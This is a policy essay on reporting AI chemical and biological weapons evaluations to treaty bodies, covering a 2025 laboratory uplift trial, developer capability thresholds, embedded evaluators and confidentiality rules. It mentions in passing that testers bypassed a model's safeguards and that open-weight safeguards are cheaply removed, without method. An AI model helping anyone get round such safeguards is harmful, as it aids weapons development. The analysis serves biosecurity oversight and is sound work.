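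METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that companies could once cite a model's poor test results as a reason to rule out serious risk. That argument fails when models beat experts on most of the tests, as they began to do in early 2025. But a high score doesn't prove that a model poses a serious risk, because the tests don't cover hands-on laboratory work.

Expert red-teaming resembles misuse more closely, because specialists follow up on a model's answers and judge whether the advice would work. It can show that a model will give a certain kind of help. In December 2025, for example, AISI reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. But red-teaming usually has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the same help a search engine would give. Experts are also unusual users, because they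 know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. A delegate has to take the expert's judgement largely on trust, since the exchanges behind it are often too sensitive to publish.

A controlled uplift trial supplies the missing comparison between people with and without access to a model. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

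Two years later the effect on written work was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners several sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (uncertainty interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they still did worse than the models alone on many of the sets. Zhang and colleagues think this was partly because people sometimes overrode a model's correct answers.

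Trials like these measure what people can write down. Making a virus also takes practical skills that biologists call tacit knowledge, such as steady hands, clean technique and the ability to notice when cells look unhealthy. To find out whether AI helps with these skills, researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had internet access with all AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop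 dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. The team told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

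Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The AI group therefore did very slightly worse on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

That does not show that AI was useless. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been nearly equal (6.5% and 6.6%), and with two more the AI group would have been ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes how far one or two participants can swing the result. The interval around the comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI having cut beginners' chances to about a quarter or having multiplied them by more than two and a half.

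The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31 people) would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More people completed the individual tasks, and the AI group appeared to do better on them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended regularly. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

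To use all this information, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to the five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. This is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the result of a planned test, because the researchers turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the ones they had planned.

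The figure of 1.4 is also easy to misuse. The same model gives only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, not the almost threefold benefit a reader might get by multiplying 1.4 across three tasks. None of these numbers measures the increase in the chance of an attack, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish.

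A sceptical delegation might ask who funded the study. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It had a seat on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over how the researchers ran the study. The researchers publicly registered their main measure before starting and registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, so it is unlikely that anyone steered the result.

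### Why the beginners failed

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn bench work by watching it. If a lack of tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, a better chatbot would not remove it, and the trial's result might hold for years.

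In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different interpretation, based on transcripts of participants' exchanges with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The trial's paper had reported signs of this in the DNA assembly task, where models often recommended the wrong materials. A beginner has little chance of noticing such mistakes. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the trial's paper, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

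Inaccurate advice from models is a less lasting obstacle than a beginner's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models' advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, giving the example of a 2026 model that recommends the right materials and method where an earlier one got both wrong. This is a good reason to expect that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift. It doesn't show how much more, because beginners would still have to carry out the advice themselves, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

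The trial is therefore outdated as evidence about current AI, though its design is not to blame. METR reports that four new leading models came out during the trial, which took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In METR's post, one of the trial's researchers proposes running such trials about twice a year and argues that a shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than money. Even on that schedule, delegates at a BWC meeting each December would mostly hear about models that companies had already replaced.

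Britain may be able to speed this up. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026 that Britain had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two purposes is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Such a lab could repeat the 2025 trial regularly, although delegations would reasonably want to know how much influence the two companies have over findings about their own models.

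### Three sentences a diplomat could rely on

No institute has written a summary of the trial for a treaty meeting. A fair one might read as follows:

1. In 2025, researchers gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus; 4 of the 77 who had AI models completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.
2. Too few people finished to settle whether AI helped them complete the work, but the AI group got further at most steps, and a later estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.
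3. These results apply to beginners using mid-2025 models with materials supplied, and they don't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help a trained scientist or someone making a chemical weapon.

The first sentence gives counts because "5.2% against 6.6%" would make a difference of one person look like a measured effect. The second is there to prevent two opposite headlines, that AI makes no difference and that it raises the danger by 40%. The three sentences need to be kept together because a delegate whose country wants no action on AI will be tempted to stop after the first, and one who wants urgent action will prefer to quote only the 1.4 figure.

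### A developer's threshold judgement

Most of what reaches diplomats is in a different form. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance, tests a new model and announces whether it treats the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on its policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use previously developed weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons of this kind.

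In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

This finding and the laboratory trial address different questions, so the contrast between them doesn't show that one is wrong or that AI went from harmless to dangerous in a year, though a delegate comparing them might draw either conclusion.

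| | The 2025 laboratory trial | Anthropic's judgement on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do beginners complete set laboratory tasks more often with AI? | Could the model significantly help someone make and use a catastrophic weapon? |
| People concerned | Beginners with little laboratory experience | For CB-1, people with basic technical training; for CB-2, those who would otherwise need leading specialists |
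| Models | Several, from mid-2025 | One, from July 2026 |
| Field | Biology | Chemistry and biology together |
| Answer | Counts, with an interval | A judgement on which side of a line the model falls |
| Use | Measuring an effect | Choosing protections for a release |

In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic said that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. The trial then detected no significant uplift on its main measure from a set of models that included Opus 4. Both statements can be true, because a company deciding on protections before release errs towards caution when it is unsure, whereas researchers running a trial don't claim an effect until the evidence for it is strong.

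The phrase "treats as having" preserves some of that caution, and a summary that said Opus 5 "can" help make weapons would lose it. Anthropic's wording also varies. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and noted some uncertainty.

The thresholds also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The old version concerned help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher threshold, so a finding of "not CB-2" may be less reassuring after the change than before. Another set of third-party notes, *Section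 2*, reports that since February 2026 the company has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. It now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, which would probably be more useful to a treaty meeting than a system card for one model.

A summary can still report a threshold judgement honestly if it says that the company made the judgement, gives the company's definition of the threshold, and includes the date. But the judgement and the 2025 trial result can't be plotted as points on the same graph.

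### Making results comparable

In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, started a working group on this problem. It includes organisations from China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological tests of AI systems. NTI warns that results depend on the testing method as well as the model, so readers may think one model is more dangerous than another when only the methods differed.

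The group plans to agree on shared terms and a minimum list of facts to report with every result. It also wants to work out when two results can be compared, and to separate what a test establishes about a capability from what it implies about biological risk. A delegate reading the 2025 trial alongside a system card needs help with those questions. Progress has been slow, given that an earlier NTI working group called for standard approaches to evaluation in October 2024, when NTI gathered experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations.

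For a treaty audience, a minimum list might include the model and date, whether its safeguards were on, who used it, what the results were compared with, how many people succeeded and what the test left out. Most of this could be published without hazardous detail, though the rules on disclosure would still apply. Chinese participation is valuable because China's delegates may trust a format more if Chinese testers helped to write it. But the reporting rules will be voluntary, Russian organisations are not among the planned members, and the group covers only biology.

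### The thinner evidence on chemical weapons

The OPCW has more scientific expertise than the ISU but less test evidence to apply it to. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay in a newsletter on monitoring weapons threats through public information, attributes this gap to the use of biological tests as a proxy for chemical ones. OpenAI, for example, treats the two fields as one risk category and uses biological tests as the indicator. Developers had a reason to start with biology, because a disease can spread by itself and kill far more people. But chemical weapons need different ingredients, equipment and suppliers. If models improved greatly at chemistry alone, they might not reach a warning threshold based on biological test scores.

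The essay's evidence doesn't support its claim that the OPCW has acknowledged this problem. The commentary it cites for the criticism dates from November 2025, four months before the OPCW report it supposedly criticises. What testers publish is stronger evidence of a gap. Anthropic's 2025 system card lists tests that include virology tasks, questions about bioweapons and an attempt to evade the screening of DNA orders, and its threat models focused on biology. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels cover both chemical and biological weapons, so a reader at the OPCW can't tell from the label alone whether a judgement rests on any chemical evidence.

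Existing chemical question sets, including DualChem and one with more than 30,000 items, test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it. There seems to be no public chemical counterpart to the 2025 laboratory trial. Someone could design one around harmless substances that take similar skills to make. Until then, the OPCW can learn what models know about chemistry but not how much they help people.

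*Mind the Chemical Gap* proposes filling the gap with another kind of test, which measures whether AI can help an analyst spot a chemical weapons programme in trade records, satellite images and other public material. The OPCW might well want such a test before relying on AI in its own work. But it would measure AI's value to defenders and leave the question of uplift unanswered.

### Tools made for biologists

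The tests described so far mostly concern chatbots. Biologists also use specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. These raise a separate problem because many of their makers are university groups that don't publish system cards. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as "Red", for high concern, and 15 as "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up.

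The index is a watch list. A Red rating means that a tool has worrying functions, but it does not measure whether anyone could use them to make a weapon. Many such tools are hard for non-specialists to operate, which has provided some protection. AI agents may be weakening that protection by lowering the expertise a user needs. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could carry out the first steps of working with these tools.

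RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date. It will publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with "trusted government audiences". A treaty channel would need similarly restricted sharing, and RAND is likely to face the same difficulty, because it would have to decide which BWC members to trust.

### Which treaty duty a finding concerns

A finding is much easier for a treaty body to use when it is paired with the treaty duty it bears on. Neither convention mentions tests of AI models, so the match in the table is an illustration, not an agreed interpretation.

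| Treaty provision | What it requires | Finding that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article I | States must never develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification | AI can help experts design a new agent |
| BWC, Article III | States must not transfer such agents to anyone, or help any state or international organisation to make or acquire them | Users abroad can download a capable model and remove its safeguards |
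| BWC, Article IV | States must prohibit and prevent these activities on their territory | AI helps beginners complete laboratory work |
| CWC, general purpose criterion | Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its purpose, type and quantity fit a permitted use | AI can propose toxic chemicals that are on no control list |
| CWC, Article VII | States must make the treaty's bans binding on people and companies, and keep a National Authority | AI helps people without training to make a toxic chemical |

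The 2025 trial belongs under Article IV because it concerns individuals acting without government support. Control over materials is one of a government's main tools, but the trial can't show how well it works because the organisers supplied the materials. If wrong advice was part of what held beginners back and the advice is getting better, governments will depend more on other barriers, including control over materials. Guerra's team at RAND recommends several, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early.

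Delegates are most likely to go wrong when they apply an evaluation result to Article I. A report that a model reached CB-1, or even CB-2, can't show a breach of the ban because it contains no evidence of any government's purpose. It might prompt members to ask whether a secret programme would now need fewer specialists and so be harder to notice.

Article III raises a harder legal question: whether a state that lets a company publish a highly capable open-weight model is helping others to acquire weapons. Guerra's team found that several open-weight models were nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Only the states parties can settle the legal question. Most of them would probably say no, because the models have many legitimate uses, and would treat the risk as a matter of prevention under Article IV.

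The CWC's general purpose criterion already covers a poison designed with AI, but declarations and routine inspections depend largely on lists of chemicals. A well-supported finding that models can design effective poisons outside the lists would therefore matter more for the OPCW's inspections than for its legal interpretation of the treaty. A finding about how models help untrained individuals would go to governments under Article VII, and each National Authority would have to get it to the police, customs officers and chemical suppliers who could act on it.

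## Clearing a finding for release: company secrets, state secrets and hazardous knowledge

An institute can have a clear result, know which treaty duty it concerns, and still not be free to send it. The developer may regard the result as a trade secret, a government may have classified it, or it may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm by spreading, for instance by showing an attacker which method works. Different people decide whether each kind of result can be released, and they follow different rules, although officials tend to call all three kinds "sensitive".

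| Reason for withholding | Who decides | Under what rule | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial confidence | The developer | Its contract with the tester and, in the EU, the AI Act | The developer's consent, or a law that requires disclosure |
| Government classification | The government that produced the information or received it in confidence | National secrecy rules | A decision by that government |
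| Information hazard | Whoever holds the information, usually the tester or the developer | Mostly their own policies; export controls cover some technical detail | Nobody's consent, though the hazard shrinks if the knowledge becomes common anyway |

A finding has to be cleared separately for company secrets, state secrets and hazardous knowledge. A company might be willing to publish a result that a government has classified, and a dangerous recipe remains dangerous even if both agree to release it.

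### What developers let testers reveal

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the clearest public example of a developer's terms, with extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish. The contracts treat an unreleased model, its outputs and any work the tester creates with it as confidential. A tester who found that such a model gave real help with a nerve agent could not tell the OPCW without asking OpenAI.

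One of the exceptions in the extracts exempts research results from confidentiality if they come from a version OpenAI has made generally available, so a tester could wait for the release, run the test again and publish. But weapons testers often need a model without its safeguards, which the public never gets, so their most informative results would stay confidential. The same extract ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a finding about a particular model has little practical value.

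The contract also allows a tester to disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to limit the disclosure. This gives Sofi a better argument for compulsory reporting than the one about competition between companies. A contract like this one would permit reporting under a national law that required developers or testers to submit weapons evaluations, but reporting through a voluntary treaty channel would need the developer's permission each time.

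OpenAI describes its work with the British and American institutes separately, so these extracts may not match the institutes' terms, which don't appear to be public in full. By May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US office early access to their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their own agreements with it to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). An institute that wanted permission to brief treaty members could ask for it in a similar renegotiation.

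Testers can also report only what their access allows them to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records in its entry on OpenAI that both institutes tested biological and chemical capabilities, and that the deepest access any outside tester received included models without filters or safety training. But no tester had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, which is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

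### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require cuts. METR can publicly question a cut without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the cuts must fall within narrow categories fixed in advance.

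These are good terms for a treaty channel to copy, but they don't yet cover chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is reviewing the chapter on those weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the most relevant expertise of the evaluators but less freedom to publish than METR. It is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators look at narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

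OpenAI's pilot is further from the subject, since none of its tasks is about biology or chemistry. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks concern whether models behave as their developers intend and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

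One of OpenAI's terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), would still be useful in Geneva. It allows the assessor to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Someone briefing treaty members could likewise tell them what is missing from a summary and whether it was withheld as a company secret, a state secret or hazardous knowledge.

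That would help because developers cut material for more than one reason. Clubic reports that Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is a trade secret. Before the October announcement, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A delegate who sees only a blank space can't tell whether the cut protects the public or a product. Labels wouldn't stop a company from giving the wrong reason, but an evaluator who had read the original could object.

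### Government secrets and the EU's duty of confidentiality

In the United States, the main rule on classification has been Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It lets authorised officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can identify the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The eligible subjects include the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction, so a government test of whether a model helps with a nerve agent could easily qualify. A company's own test would not normally qualify, because the government doesn't control it. But a developer that agreed to classified testing by the US office might be unable to publish a result about its own model.

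In Britain, the person who creates a document marks it "official", "secret" or "top secret" according to the damage a leak would do. By custom, a government that receives another's secret in confidence doesn't pass it on without permission. This matters for joint work between institutes, because if AISI used American classified material in a finding, the US government would have a say in whether treaty officials in Geneva could be told about it. Governments share secrets with allies under security agreements, but no such agreement covers all the members of either treaty.

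Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, and public and national security interests. This duty covers the risk assessments that developers submit. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but this exception probably doesn't cover the OPCW or the ISU, because neither is a foreign regulator. The AI Office could still send them a summary with the confidential parts removed or ask the developer for consent, and the developer can share its own assessment.

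### Hazardous knowledge and the 2022 drug-discovery case

No general law defines when a test result is too dangerous to share. Export controls come closest. In many countries they cover technical knowledge for making weapons as well as goods, so an official might need a licence before emailing laboratory details abroad. Beyond that, testers rely on judgement and on principles such as the one Canada's institute has proposed, which is to be open about methods but withhold hazardous data.

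Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that uses AI to search for new medicines, had to make this judgement in 2021, before there were any AI safety institutes. It had been invited to speak at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference that brings scientists and disarmament experts together every two years to discuss developments that may affect the two weapons conventions. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, helps run the conference. The organisers asked the firm to talk about how someone might misuse such technology, a question its scientists, including Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, had never seriously considered.

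The scientists set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It also proposed new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. The scientists made none of the molecules and didn't check whether anyone could.

The company presented the work at the conference and then published a peer-reviewed commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts. By then the authors included two people who knew arms control, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who wrote in a personal capacity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical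 weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

The paper gave the number of molecules, the time taken, the name of one known agent and a general account of the work. It left out the details of the approach and a list of the new molecules. The journal's reviewers were able to see the withheld details so that they could check the claim independently. This combination of a public paper, a talk to specialists and a closed file for a few readers is close to what an institute would need for a treaty channel.

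The case was also easier than an institute's would be. The company was reporting on its own software, so it needed no developer's permission, and no government had classified the work. The researchers had only the hazard to consider, and they decided among themselves how to handle it, with no rule to follow. The finding reached arms-control specialists by chance, because a government laboratory had invited the company to think about misuse. No treaty procedure was involved, and an institute might wait a long time for a similar invitation.

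Withholding the details also offered limited protection. The commentary acknowledged that similar software was openly available, so a skilled person could probably have repeated the work without the missing details. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the danger of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. That objection has some merit, since predicting that a molecule is toxic is much easier than making a weapon from it. A diplomat reading the commentary would have needed a chemist's help to judge how serious the danger was.

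### How the OPCW protects what it receives

The CWC's negotiators had to deal with secrets from the start, because inspectors see inside chemical plants that belong to competing companies. The basic rules are in the treaty itself, in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. OPCW (2017) sets out the detailed procedures in its Policy on Confidentiality. If Britain sent an AI test result to The Hague as confidential information, it would go through roughly these steps:

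1. An official British representative hands it over, and the Secretariat registers what it received and from whom.
2. The unit that receives it checks whether it is confidential. It is if Britain has marked it so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage the country concerned or the working of the treaty.
3. Britain chooses one of three classes. For "OPCW Restricted", a leak would be prejudicial to the treaty, a country or a company. For "OPCW Protected" it could cause substantial damage, and for "OPCW Highly Protected" serious damage. If Britain sends the paper unmarked, the Director-General gives it a provisional class and consults London.
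4. Only staff who need the paper for their work may see it, whatever their rank. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Secretariat logs each access, and for the highest class it gives permission in writing, case by case.
5. The Director-General may give the paper to another member that needs it for a particular purpose, if Britain agrees. That country must protect it at least as well as it protects comparable secrets of its own.
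6. To release it beyond the OPCW and its members' governments, the Secretariat needs the consent of the country it concerns or a decision by the Executive Council or the Conference. The Director-General can propose conditions, such as showing the paper only on a screen or only for the length of a meeting.
7. If someone leaks it, the Director-General investigates. Staff face discipline and, in serious cases, the loss of their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles cases that involve both a member country and the organisation.

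All members routinely receive some information, such as countries' declarations, so they can check each other's compliance. AI test results aren't part of this routine sharing, so a country that submitted one could probably limit who sees it. In guidance for National Authorities, OPCW (2008) states that the submitting country has "ultimate authority" over the information's classification and method of delivery.

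Although the procedures were written for chemical plants, they suit AI findings fairly well. The Director-General considers harm to commercial firms when weighing confidentiality, so a developer's secret could get protection. The main difficulty is submitting the finding. The policy lists states, inspections and the Secretariat's own analysis as sources of confidential information, but not a company or an institute acting alone. An institute would have to send its finding through its government, which would then choose the confidentiality class. The sender would also have to explain why the finding matters to the treaty, because the OPCW may not collect confidential information that is irrelevant to it.

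The Annex is less suited to information hazards. It mainly protects the owner of a secret, such as a company that doesn't want a rival to see its process, whereas an AI finding may endanger people unconnected to the sender or recipient. The highest class does cover information whose release would seriously damage the treaty's "aims and purpose", and a working recipe for a nerve agent would surely qualify. A developer might worry more about the remedies for a leak, because under the Annex the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and member countries must cooperate with an investigation only "to the extent possible".

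### What the BWC has instead

The BWC has no equivalent of the CWC's Confidentiality Annex. None of its fifteen articles deals with confidential information, and its members have no treaty duty to protect what they receive from one another. The draft protocol that negotiators abandoned in 2001 would have made the head of a new organisation responsible for protecting secrets, in wording very similar to the annex's.

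Members do have a modest confidentiality arrangement for their yearly forms on laboratories and disease outbreaks. A country can make its form public or restrict it to other states parties, who should not pass it on without permission. The ISU keeps the forms on its website. The arrangement has no sensitivity levels and no penalties for leaks, and the forms were never meant to hold secrets that could help someone make a weapon.

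The ISU's staff do have confidentiality rules to follow, because they are UN officials. A 2007 bulletin from the Secretary-General lets UN staff mark papers "confidential" or "strictly confidential", including papers that outsiders supply in confidence. The ISU could therefore accept a confidential document and keep it confidential. But the bulletin binds only UN staff, so it would not stop delegates from discussing the document. Accepting it would also put a very small office in the awkward position of holding a paper that most of the countries it serves could not read.

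Most official BWC documents become public. The UN's disarmament office posts countries' working papers, meeting reports, and many statements and presentations. Guthrie's daily reports cover what delegates say in open session. Delegations can meet in private and share informal drafts that never become official documents, but the secrecy of those meetings and drafts depends on custom and goodwill.

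The same finding would therefore need more redaction for the BWC than for the OPCW. At the OPCW, a government could mark a summary "Protected" and cite a written duty of confidentiality if it leaked, whereas marking a summary "restricted" at the BWC would only be a request. Countries could agree on confidentiality rules before a BWC briefing, for instance by having each delegation sign a short undertaking to receive the paper. This would be quicker than amending the treaty, but its force would depend on the signatories.

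### Recipients who may have weapons programmes

Both treaties have members that other members suspect of cheating. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea, both BWC members, of running biological weapons programmes. Russia denies the accusation. Syria used chemical weapons while a member of the CWC. When an institute decides which findings are hazardous, it has to allow for readers in states like these.

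Most published tests measure whether AI helps beginners. A government programme employs trained scientists, so it would gain almost nothing from the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. It would gain more from a finding that a model had helped experts past a particular obstacle, or from a working method of bypassing a developer's safeguards. Results about experts are therefore riskier to share with governments than results about beginners, even though the public finds the latter more alarming.

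Countries with a strong AI industry can run their own tests on models that anyone can download. Russia or China would learn little from overall figures beyond what their own specialists could find out. Details about closed models could reveal more, because an outsider can't easily reproduce tests on a version without safeguards.

The OPCW's need-to-know rule would let a government send a paper to some members and not others, but the countries left out would have reason to complain, and the BWC has no such rule. It is safer to assume that anything sent to all members will reach a weapons programme and, eventually, a journalist. Restricting a summary can still give a developer time to fix a fault, or spare it bad publicity before a release, but it can't make a hazardous detail safe to include.

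### One result in three versions

The result, company and model in this example are invented. Suppose that in spring 2027 an institute recruits 60 chemistry graduates and asks each to write a plan for making a harmless substance that takes some of the same skills as a chemical weapon. Thirty can use the internet and an unreleased AI model without its safeguards, and the other thirty can use only the internet. Specialists who don't know which group wrote which plan judge that 18 of the AI group's 30 plans would work, compared with 9 of the other group's 30. The testers also find a way to get similar help from the model with its safeguards on, and the developer fixes the weakness.

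The public statement might read:

> The institute tested a leading AI model and found that it can give people with some chemistry training useful help with tasks relevant to chemical weapons. The developer has strengthened the model's safeguards. The study used a harmless substitute and involved no laboratory work.

The restricted summary for states could include much more:

> In spring 2027 the institute gave 60 chemistry graduates a planning task that stood in for work on a chemical weapon. Of the 30 who had an AI model without safeguards, 18 wrote a workable plan, compared with 9 of the 30 who had only the internet. The model roughly doubled the success rate, though the plausible range is 1.1 to 3.7 times. Nobody tried to carry out a plan. The institute expects models that anyone can download to reach this level within about a year, and suggests that National Authorities review how suppliers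 check their customers. At the developer's request, this summary omits the model's name until the model is released. It also omits details of the task and of a safeguard failure, now corrected, because they could help an attacker.

The closed technical annex would identify the model and the substitute substance, and include the task instructions, the specialists' reasons for passing or failing each plan, and how the testers got round the safeguards. Its readers might be the developer's security staff, the institute and a few cleared specialists in governments that already share secrets. If the OPCW needed to check the finding, some of its chemists could read the annex as "Highly Protected" information. Nobody would circulate it at a treaty meeting. The participants' exchanges with the model could stay on the institute's computers, since few readers of the annex would need them.

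Most of the details cut from the annex to produce the summary are removed because they are hazardous. The model's name is withheld for commercial reasons, and the developer could agree in advance to lift that restriction on the day of release. Classification would apply if, for example, a defence laboratory had chosen the substitute substance. Its government would then decide separately who could learn what the substance was.

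The institute should issue the public statement and the restricted summary on the same day. If the summary came first and leaked, delegates would read press reports of "AI doubles chemical weapons success" before the institute had mentioned harmless substitutes. The developer should see the summary beforehand, because a reader who knew which companies were about to release a model might guess the developer even with its name removed. It should be able to request cuts in agreed categories, as Anthropic can with METR, but not to block the summary.

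### Whether a cleared briefing is worth hearing

An ambassador who heard only the public statement could reasonably question the need for a briefing in Geneva. System cards already contain similar statements, and Britain gave delegates no more detail in its November speech to the OPCW. If clearance always reduced findings to that level of detail, a treaty channel would not be worth the effort.

But the restricted summary in the example went through the same clearance, and most delegations would learn several things from it that they could not have learned elsewhere. It includes a comparison group, a range of uncertainty, a forecast and something for governments to do. None of this would help anyone make a poison. Delegates deciding how to respond need to know how large an effect is and who it applies to, but not how to reproduce it. The 2022 commentary gained wide attention even though its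 method was withheld.

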